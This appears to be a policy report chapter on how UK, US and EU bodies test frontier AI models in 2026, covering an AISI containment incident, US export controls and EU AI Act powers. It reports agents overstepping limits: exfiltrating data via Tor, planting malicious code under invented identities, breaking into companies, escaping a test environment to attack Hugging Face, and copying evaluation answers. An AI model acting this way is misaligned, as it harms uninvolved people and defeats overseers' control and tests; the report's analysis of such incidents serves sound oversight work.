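Containment failed at the AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving the system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour, but the unwanted activity had begun on 25 July.

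In the most serious case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. It invented online identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
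| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about 21% of its runs, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because the nine runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

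AISI accepted part of the blame. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going outside its limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and no system monitored the runs as they happened. Some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so these errors don't explain every case. AISI also conceded that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough. It had some warning, because in April it had reported that an agent inside one of its own closed test environments had worked out which organisation was running it and who one of the human operators was.

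Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that Anthropic thanked AISI for its leadership and OpenAI called for better standards for test environments. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that finding new behaviour of this kind was exactly what AISI was for. That is a fair defence of the discovery but a less convincing defence of the exercise, because AISI learned how the model behaves by exposing strangers to it.

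AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of its work (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). With support from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. It described this as a first phase. AISI had also said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. AISI itself decided both to pause the evaluations and to end the pause, much as a developer decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough.

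### Should governments repeat dangerous tests?

Every organisation that repeats a hazardous test adds another chance of an accident. If each evaluator has a 2% chance of a serious accident with a given model, four evaluators working separately have a combined chance of

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%.

A second or third team has to find enough to justify its testing. The case for more testing is strong when the team uses a different method, and weak when it repeats a dangerous exercise to confirm a number.

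InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek news report, describes similar breaches during tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. AISI's incident therefore doesn't show that governments should leave such tests to industry. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real companies, after a testing partner's environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake. Two of the companies learned of the break-in from Anthropic. AISI made a different error, since it had chosen to allow internet access, but it noticed its incident within days.

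InfoCom discusses an open letter with 499 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories ask everyone who develops, runs or tests models with hacking abilities to keep those models off the internet by default, and they propose an international body to set containment standards. Governments could adopt the offline default immediately. AISI's September evaluation of GPT-6 Astra showed that testers can use a simulation to detect the kind of attack that an agent had attempted against real people in July.

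Isolation has drawbacks. A sealed network can't reproduce everything an attacker would find online, and a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it. Isolation can also fail. Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment based on AISI's framework and copied the answers to an evaluation from GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. Building on the same free tools saves evaluators a great deal of work, but one weakness can then affect all of them.

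### Access that another government can stop

In September 2026 AISI lost access to one of the models it most wanted to test. The change had begun in June. A White House order that month provided for the US government to preview the most capable models before any other trusted partner, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The scheme was voluntary, and a classified threshold determined which models it covered. In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their restricted cyber models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official replied that companies took part voluntarily.

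Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and did not let AISI test it. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had access. He pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

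Later that month Politico reported that the request to OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test first had come from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this policy applied to every new frontier model from an American company. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. The British government said that AISI continued to work closely with Washington and with both companies.

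The request concerned the order of testing and was not a permanent ban, but the difference may be small for an institute that tries to test models before release. If the US review lasts until launch day, AISI can examine only the finished product, with the same access as any other customer, and it did not have even that access to Mythos 5.1.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Narayan (Butcher 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The next day, Narayan said that the models AISI was testing included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how secure this access was, he told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express. By November,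 AISI was again among the outside testers of an Anthropic model, Mythos 5.2.

A British law might not have prevented the gap. Parliament could ban sales of a frontier model in the UK until AISI had tested it, which would give developers a strong reason to cooperate. But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone in Britain, so there were no sales to ban, and a British law cannot oblige an American company to defy its own government. Legal powers would help most with models that a developer wants to sell in Britain and that the US government doesn't mind sharing.

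Butcher describes the legislation that Narayan was preparing in October as amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the duty to report AI-related security breaches. The duty would fall on companies that run critical national infrastructure, not on the developers whose models AISI tests.

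## The US testing centre: voluntary agreements and decisions taken elsewhere

CAISI, like its British counterpart, tests models under voluntary agreements and can't make a developer do anything, but other parts of the US government can. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which CAISI belongs to, used export law to cut off access to Anthropic's two most powerful models, and the restrictions lasted 18 days. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision.

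### What CAISI and the companies agreed

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created under a 2023 executive order. It is part of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department, and it signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after public release. They did not provide for publishing the results and did not cover every frontier developer.

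The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI but kept its testing role. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to match the administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the companies supply models before release, often with reduced safeguards or none, and CAISI can test them again afterwards. CAISI runs the evaluations, shares information with the companies and serves as industry's main contact in government for testing. Any resulting product changes are voluntary. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

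By then CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, or roughly two a month since the first agreements. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 both list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or it may have reported its findings privately. Its work on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 shows that it can find serious flaws.

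### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Officials had argued for weeks about how restrictive and compulsory its testing programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with 60 days to set up a way of assessing what AI models can do in cyber operations.

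Under the order, the agencies develop classified tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners may get the model well before the public does, so that organisations such as critical infrastructure companies can strengthen their defences. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days of government access.

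All of this is voluntary, and that part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets.

The order does not mention CAISI. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, but don't have to give CAISI any of the work. Giving the NSA a central role makes some sense, because it knows far more than a standards agency about how hostile states attack computer networks. But the order's testing scheme covers only cyber capabilities, while CAISI's agreements cover national security risks more broadly.

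A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI could continue testing internally and sharing results with other agencies. According to the report, which Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

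Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House on 30 June to let CAISI publish again where possible. In his letter, which appears in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he supported the NSA's involvement but argued that outside researchers benefit from published results. He also said CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. As of 8 November, the centre had still not resumed publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

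### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June, days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

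Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards. He said the method could make a cyber weapon work, and that the administration acted only after Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method, as the company understood it, amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find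 them without any bypass.

Evaluators could have done a lot to settle this by giving Fable, with the bypass, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without one, the same set of flaws to find and exploit. If Fable had done no better, withdrawing it would have protected very little. CAISI was well placed to run this comparison because it had agreements with both companies, but neither it nor anyone else in the government has published such a result.

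CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic switched it off, according to Transformer, which also reports that officials briefed CAISI's director, Chris Fall, on what the model could do. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. The government appears to have acted on a narrower method that a company brought to it, not on a discovery by its own testers.

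Accounts of who made the decision conflict. Transformer describes a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders, in which CAISI had only a marginal role. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Amazon raised its concerns with Bessent, although he doesn't oversee AI testing. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was the responsibility of another part of the department and cited CAISI.

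Both accounts may be partly true. Kessler identified the office responsible for assessing models, but he did not say that CAISI had recommended the order or describe what it had found. There was no formal interagency review, and Kessler told the committee that the government did not need one. Because CAISI had stopped publishing, outsiders could not check whether its results supported the order.

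### The legal authority

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it tell a company privately that certain exports need a licence. According to Just Security, it had often sent such letters to American companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. A letter takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

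Export law covers "technology", meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and it treats releasing such technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. These rules could apply to a model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power could use to run a copy. But Anthropic's customers send requests to the company's servers and get answers back, without ever receiving the weights. Rozenshtein thinks some of those answers could arguably count as controlled technology if they would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

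Treating all remote use as an export is harder to justify. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a remote server is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members didn't think the department already had that power. The military-intelligence regulation also applies only to particular countries, while the letter applied to foreigners everywhere. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, and Mayer Brown called the worldwide licence requirement unprecedented. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order.

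The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A letter dated 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned to general use the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. This is not a technical standard another developer could test its model against. When the first restrictions ended, it was still unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concern.

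### The delay of GPT-5.6

While the controls on Anthropic were still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The request came from Cairncross's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, and its source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability. OpenAI, which had already previewed the model for officials, agreed. It said in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were.

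CAISI had a clearer role this time. It carried out further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI then released the model to the public on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after exchanges with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". His comments are some evidence that the testing was useful, but he had good reason to compliment officials who could delay his next product, and he did not say which changes came from CAISI's work.

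| | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing | CAISI, reportedly days before the order; AISI before launch | CAISI, during the limited release |
| Decision | Commerce Secretary Lutnick, amid pressure from the White House, Treasury and business | White House offices made a request; OpenAI accepted |
| Legal authority | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations | None claimed |
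| Length | 18 days, with partial access to Mythos 5 after 14 | 13 days between limited and general release |

The White House denied it had cleared GPT-5.6 for release. An official said companies needed no permission and the timing was entirely up to them. That is formally correct, but OpenAI received the request about two weeks after Commerce had shut its main rival out of the market. When a congressman later asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's voluntary process. Companies may well treat the next request as compulsory.

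The United States has enforcement power over model releases but no published standard for using it. A developer can't know in advance which test results will lead to an order, and CAISI can't require a restriction when its own tests find something dangerous. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe release through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. That position fits the company's interests. Such a process would also help CAISI, because officials would need its measurements to justify a decision.

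### Contractors and a national AI laboratory

CAISI gives some technical work to outside organisations. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes the data company's partnership with the centre, which began in February 2025. Scale builds benchmarks and runs the technical tests, while the government provides subject expertise and decides what the results mean for policy. Scale wants to expand this arrangement. Agencies would choose the most important risks and commission outside evaluators to build tests before a crisis, and developers would provide early access. The company says this would not require a new law or agency.

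Scale is promoting a system that would bring it business. It also works with leading AI developers, so it could end up testing its own customers' models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a larger, more permanent contractor. The Commerce Department would sponsor a federally funded research and development centre, which is a laboratory that an outside organisation manages for an agency over the long term. Caltech, for example, runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The AI laboratory would develop tests, assess the security of American and foreign models, and help decide which models warrant export controls. CAISI would remain inside the government and oversee the laboratory.

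The laboratory's main attraction is its freedom from federal hiring and pay rules. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. The laboratory could also appeal to researchers who want to publish work that a company would keep secret.

The proposal gives two possible sizes. A prototype with a few dozen researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full laboratory, the comparison is the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That comes to

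$130 million ÷ 700 ≈ $186,000

per person for everything, including computers and buildings. A laboratory on this budget could escape the pay cap and still be unable to afford many senior people at industry rates. It would need more money per head, or enough researchers who would accept less than a company would pay them.

Federal rules also require a sponsoring agency to show that it can evaluate the laboratory's work, so the government would still need its own experts. Recent laboratories of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up, which is a long time in this field. The freedom to publish is also less secure than the proposal implies, since a government that stopped CAISI's reports could try to stop a contractor's.

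### How much money CAISI has

Published figures for CAISI's budget look inconsistent, but they mostly count different things. Associated Press gives $10 million a year, which matches the regular allocation from Congress. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026 because it also counts half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years:

$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million.

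The two comparisons with Britain are also consistent. Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, and Transformer reports that AISI's budget is almost six times CAISI's. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million, so both imply that AISI spends about $80–90 million a year. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff.

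The export-control bureau has asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. The increase alone is about 12 times CAISI's total funding for 2026.

In the last week of June, the House science committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million. Some members wanted more, but House rules stopped them from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling. The bill would also write CAISI's duties into law, making it harder for an administration to abolish the centre, and would order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private auditors. Nobody had formally introduced the draft by July, and it had lost most Democrats' support over a clause overriding state laws.

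More money would mainly let CAISI test more models and test them more thoroughly. Even with $100 million, it could not require anyone to act on its findings.

### The reporting line to the White House

CAISI has struggled to keep a leader. Fall took over in April 2026, after the White House removed his predecessor, Collin Burns, within days. Fall resigned about three months later. A Commerce official said his appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* on the resignation, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent head, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was running it as well as his own agency.

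By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the details remain uncertain. The White House said that Trump had formally set up a "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force.

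Critics fear that officials close to the president could soften or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry or the administration. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, objected that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights aside. After June's events, there is also a risk that a company already in conflict with the White House can't be sure a bad result is honest if the White House controls the tests. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order against it.

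Supporters of the new arrangement think it could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. The June decisions give them a good argument, because Fall was holding technical meetings while Bessent, Lutnick and Wiles decided what would happen. A tester with direct access to those three might at least have made them look at the evidence. AISI's experience also supports their view. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the British prime minister on AI, and Transformer believes that AISI has more influence across its government than CAISI has in Washington.

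Formal distance from the White House had done little to protect CAISI, which lost a director and its right to publish while it still reported through NIST. The new reporting line is therefore a smaller change than it first appears, but CAISI also has little independence left to lose. AISI has political connections but also publishes regularly, so outsiders can compare at least some of its findings with what ministers and companies say. Congress could require CAISI to publish whatever it safely can, wherever it sits in government.

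## The EU AI Office: legal powers and contracted evaluators

Unlike AISI and CAISI, the EU's AI Office can demand a model for testing, and the European Commission, which the Office belongs to, can fine a developer that refuses. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. As far as is publicly known, by early December the Office had used only the mildest of them, the right to demand information. It was still paying outside organisations to build many of the tests it would need to use the stronger ones.

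The powers cover general-purpose AI models, the kind that can do many different tasks. Companies that offer one in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must also evaluate these models and try to break their safeguards, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). Releasing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties.

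### How a compelled evaluation would run

If the Office doubts a developer's claim that its new model is no better at hacking than the last one, it can begin with a "structured dialogue", in which officials ask about the company's internal tests and safeguards, or send a formal request straight away. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, the Commission can demand the documents that the developer is already required to keep, plus any other information it needs to check compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for misleading answers.

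If the answers don't settle whether the company complies, the Office can test the model under the European Commission's *Article 92*, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also test a model without first asking for documents if it is investigating a systemic risk to the EU, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel.

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, also lets evaluators ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must remove technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation, so it could not leave on a filter that hides what the model can do. The Commission can also make the developer switch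 off any logging of the tests. Otherwise the developer could read the questions and train its next model on them.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and the article doesn't make an evaluation a condition of doing so, even though this measure is harsher. A developer can offer commitments to avoid an order, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The implementing regulation also allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if the Commission finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage.

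The European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules, withholds information or gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93. The Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before any fine, the developer sees the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

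For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. That is a large sum, but 3% of a year's turnover is only what the company takes in over

0.03 × 365 ≈ 11 days.

Losing the European market for a few months could cost a large developer more than the fine.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But none of these AI Act articles requires developers to wait for approval, so they can launch a model while the Office is still reading their documents.

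### What the scientific panel can start

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, mostly academics, whom the Commission appoints for renewable two-year terms. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground matters if the developer has not declared that the model meets those conditions. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least a simple majority of the members, 31 of the 60, must support it.

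An alert allows the Commission to investigate but doesn't oblige it to. In practice, it mainly gives the Office a strong reason to go straight to testing. The panel can't itself demand access to a model. It can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf, but otherwise its members must rely on what they already know or can find out.

The European Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that help improve themselves. No alert appears to have become public since.

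### Developers still do most of the testing

The law relies on developers to produce most of the evidence. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. Companies can choose to follow it to show that they meet their duties, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. A company can comply in another way, but the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

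The Code's safety and security chapter, as published, asks developers of the most capable models to evaluate each model for at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. The tests must be at least state of the art and cover what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable and explains its decision in a report to the AI Office.

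The developer must also have qualified, independent outsiders test the model, with two exceptions. It can skip outside testing for a particular risk if the model is at least as safe in that respect as an earlier model that meets the Code's conditions for a safe reference. The second exception applies if the developer looked for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, but could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

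Both exceptions are understandable. Repeating every outside test after a minor update would waste scarce expertise, and developers cannot use outside evaluators if none are available. But the developer itself compares the new model with the earlier one and conducts the search for evaluators. The rule might have eased a shortage of evaluators by creating demand for them, but the exception for failed searches makes that shortage a reason to go without them. The Office can check whether a company has used the exceptions honestly, but it needs staff who can recognise a poor comparison or a half-hearted search.

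### What the Office pays others to build

In July 2025 the Office invited bids for technical help with enforcement. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the total at €9,080,000. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reports that the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund, and that bids were due by 25 August.

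The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six contracts, or lots. Four of them match the four risks in the Code, and a fifth covers "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how a model and society affect each other. Contractors on these five lots run workshops with the Office to work out how harm could happen and what level of model ability should cause concern. They build new tests, adapt public ones, and write a standard procedure for assessing the results. They also brief the Office regularly on new models and incidents, and can carry out red teaming or uplift studies on request. The sixth lot pays for software and cloud support for testing AI agents.

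The work on thresholds matters because, if the Office had its own, it would not have to rely on those set by developers. It could then disagree with a company about the point at which a model becomes dangerous, as well as about a test score.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners, and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. The work will last three years. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red teaming on the manipulation lot. The consultancy Technopolis leads the sociotechnical lot, with partners that include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) gives the project's dates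 as January 2026 to late 2028. Technopolis, which is now building tools to enforce the law, had earlier helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice, a guide to complying with it.

The sum is small for so much work. Spread evenly over three years and six lots, it comes to

€9.08 million ÷ 3 ÷ 6 ≈ €0.5 million

per lot per year. That is about as much as a single audit at the lowest level in Brundage and colleagues' scheme could cost, and it has to pay for designing tests as well. The tender does not pay for the Office's own staff, so it understates what the Office can do, but it can't support frequent, large evaluations.

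### Who controls the tests, and who else the testers work for

The tender requires the new evaluation tools to be "private to the Commission", which keeps the questions out of training data and stops developers from preparing for them. This secrecy protects only the new tools. Developers may already have trained their models on the public tests that contractors adapt. The contractors also know what is in the private tests, and one that later tests models for a developer can reuse the methods and ideas behind them without revealing the questions.

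Some contractors already work for several governments. SecureBio had an earlier contract with CAISI for biological tests (SecureBio, 2026). DSIT, the UK's technology department, hired SaferAI to examine AISI's methods of assessing risk (*Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*, 2025). Governments get experienced people this way and can avoid paying for the same groundwork twice, but American and European tests for biological risk may then miss the same dangers.

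An outside evaluator may also have worked for the company whose model it tests. The Act requires experts the Commission appoints under Article 92 to be independent of developers. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, officials must consider any contracts an expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. They must also consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources. A recent contract counts against an expert but doesn't automatically disqualify them.

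This leaves more experienced testers available than an outright ban would, and means officials must judge each case. They must also consider whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before, perhaps so that no expert comes to depend on its fees. In such a small field, that could count against the people with the most relevant experience.

Developers can object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the legal criteria. This standard makes it harder for a company to delay a test by challenging the expert. The regulation sets no waiting period before experts can join a developer afterwards, but they remain bound by confidentiality.

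These rules apply to experts who carry out evaluations for the Commission. A contractor that only designs the tests appears to fall outside them, though general EU rules on conflicts of interest in public contracts may still apply. The two roles could also overlap. The Commission can appoint experts through an open call, through ordinary procurement or directly from the scientific panel. The panel includes Brundage, whose institute campaigns for private audits, and Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI. Panel members publish declarations of interest, which disclose such ties but do not remove them.

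### The first months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies before the EU authorities, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which fell on the weekend when Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen wrote about enforcement on LinkedIn, so the later date may be when the requests were announced.

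One set of requests covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that the recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal compliance talks with the Office. Arab48 says the replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, concerned safety and security. If Mondaq's more precise breakdown is right, the number of companies that had to answer safety questions is not public.

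The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. Mondaq explains that a company may decline to answer a "simple" request when the Office is supervising certain AI systems rather than models. Article 91 gives developers of general-purpose models no such option, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to reply.

The requests followed a series of accidents that summer. In mid-July an agent running on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that developers should get their models under control and that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict or recall them. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit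 Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission had not ordered a recall, and a request for information doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. As of early December, no Article 92 evaluation, Article 93 order or fine appears to have become public.

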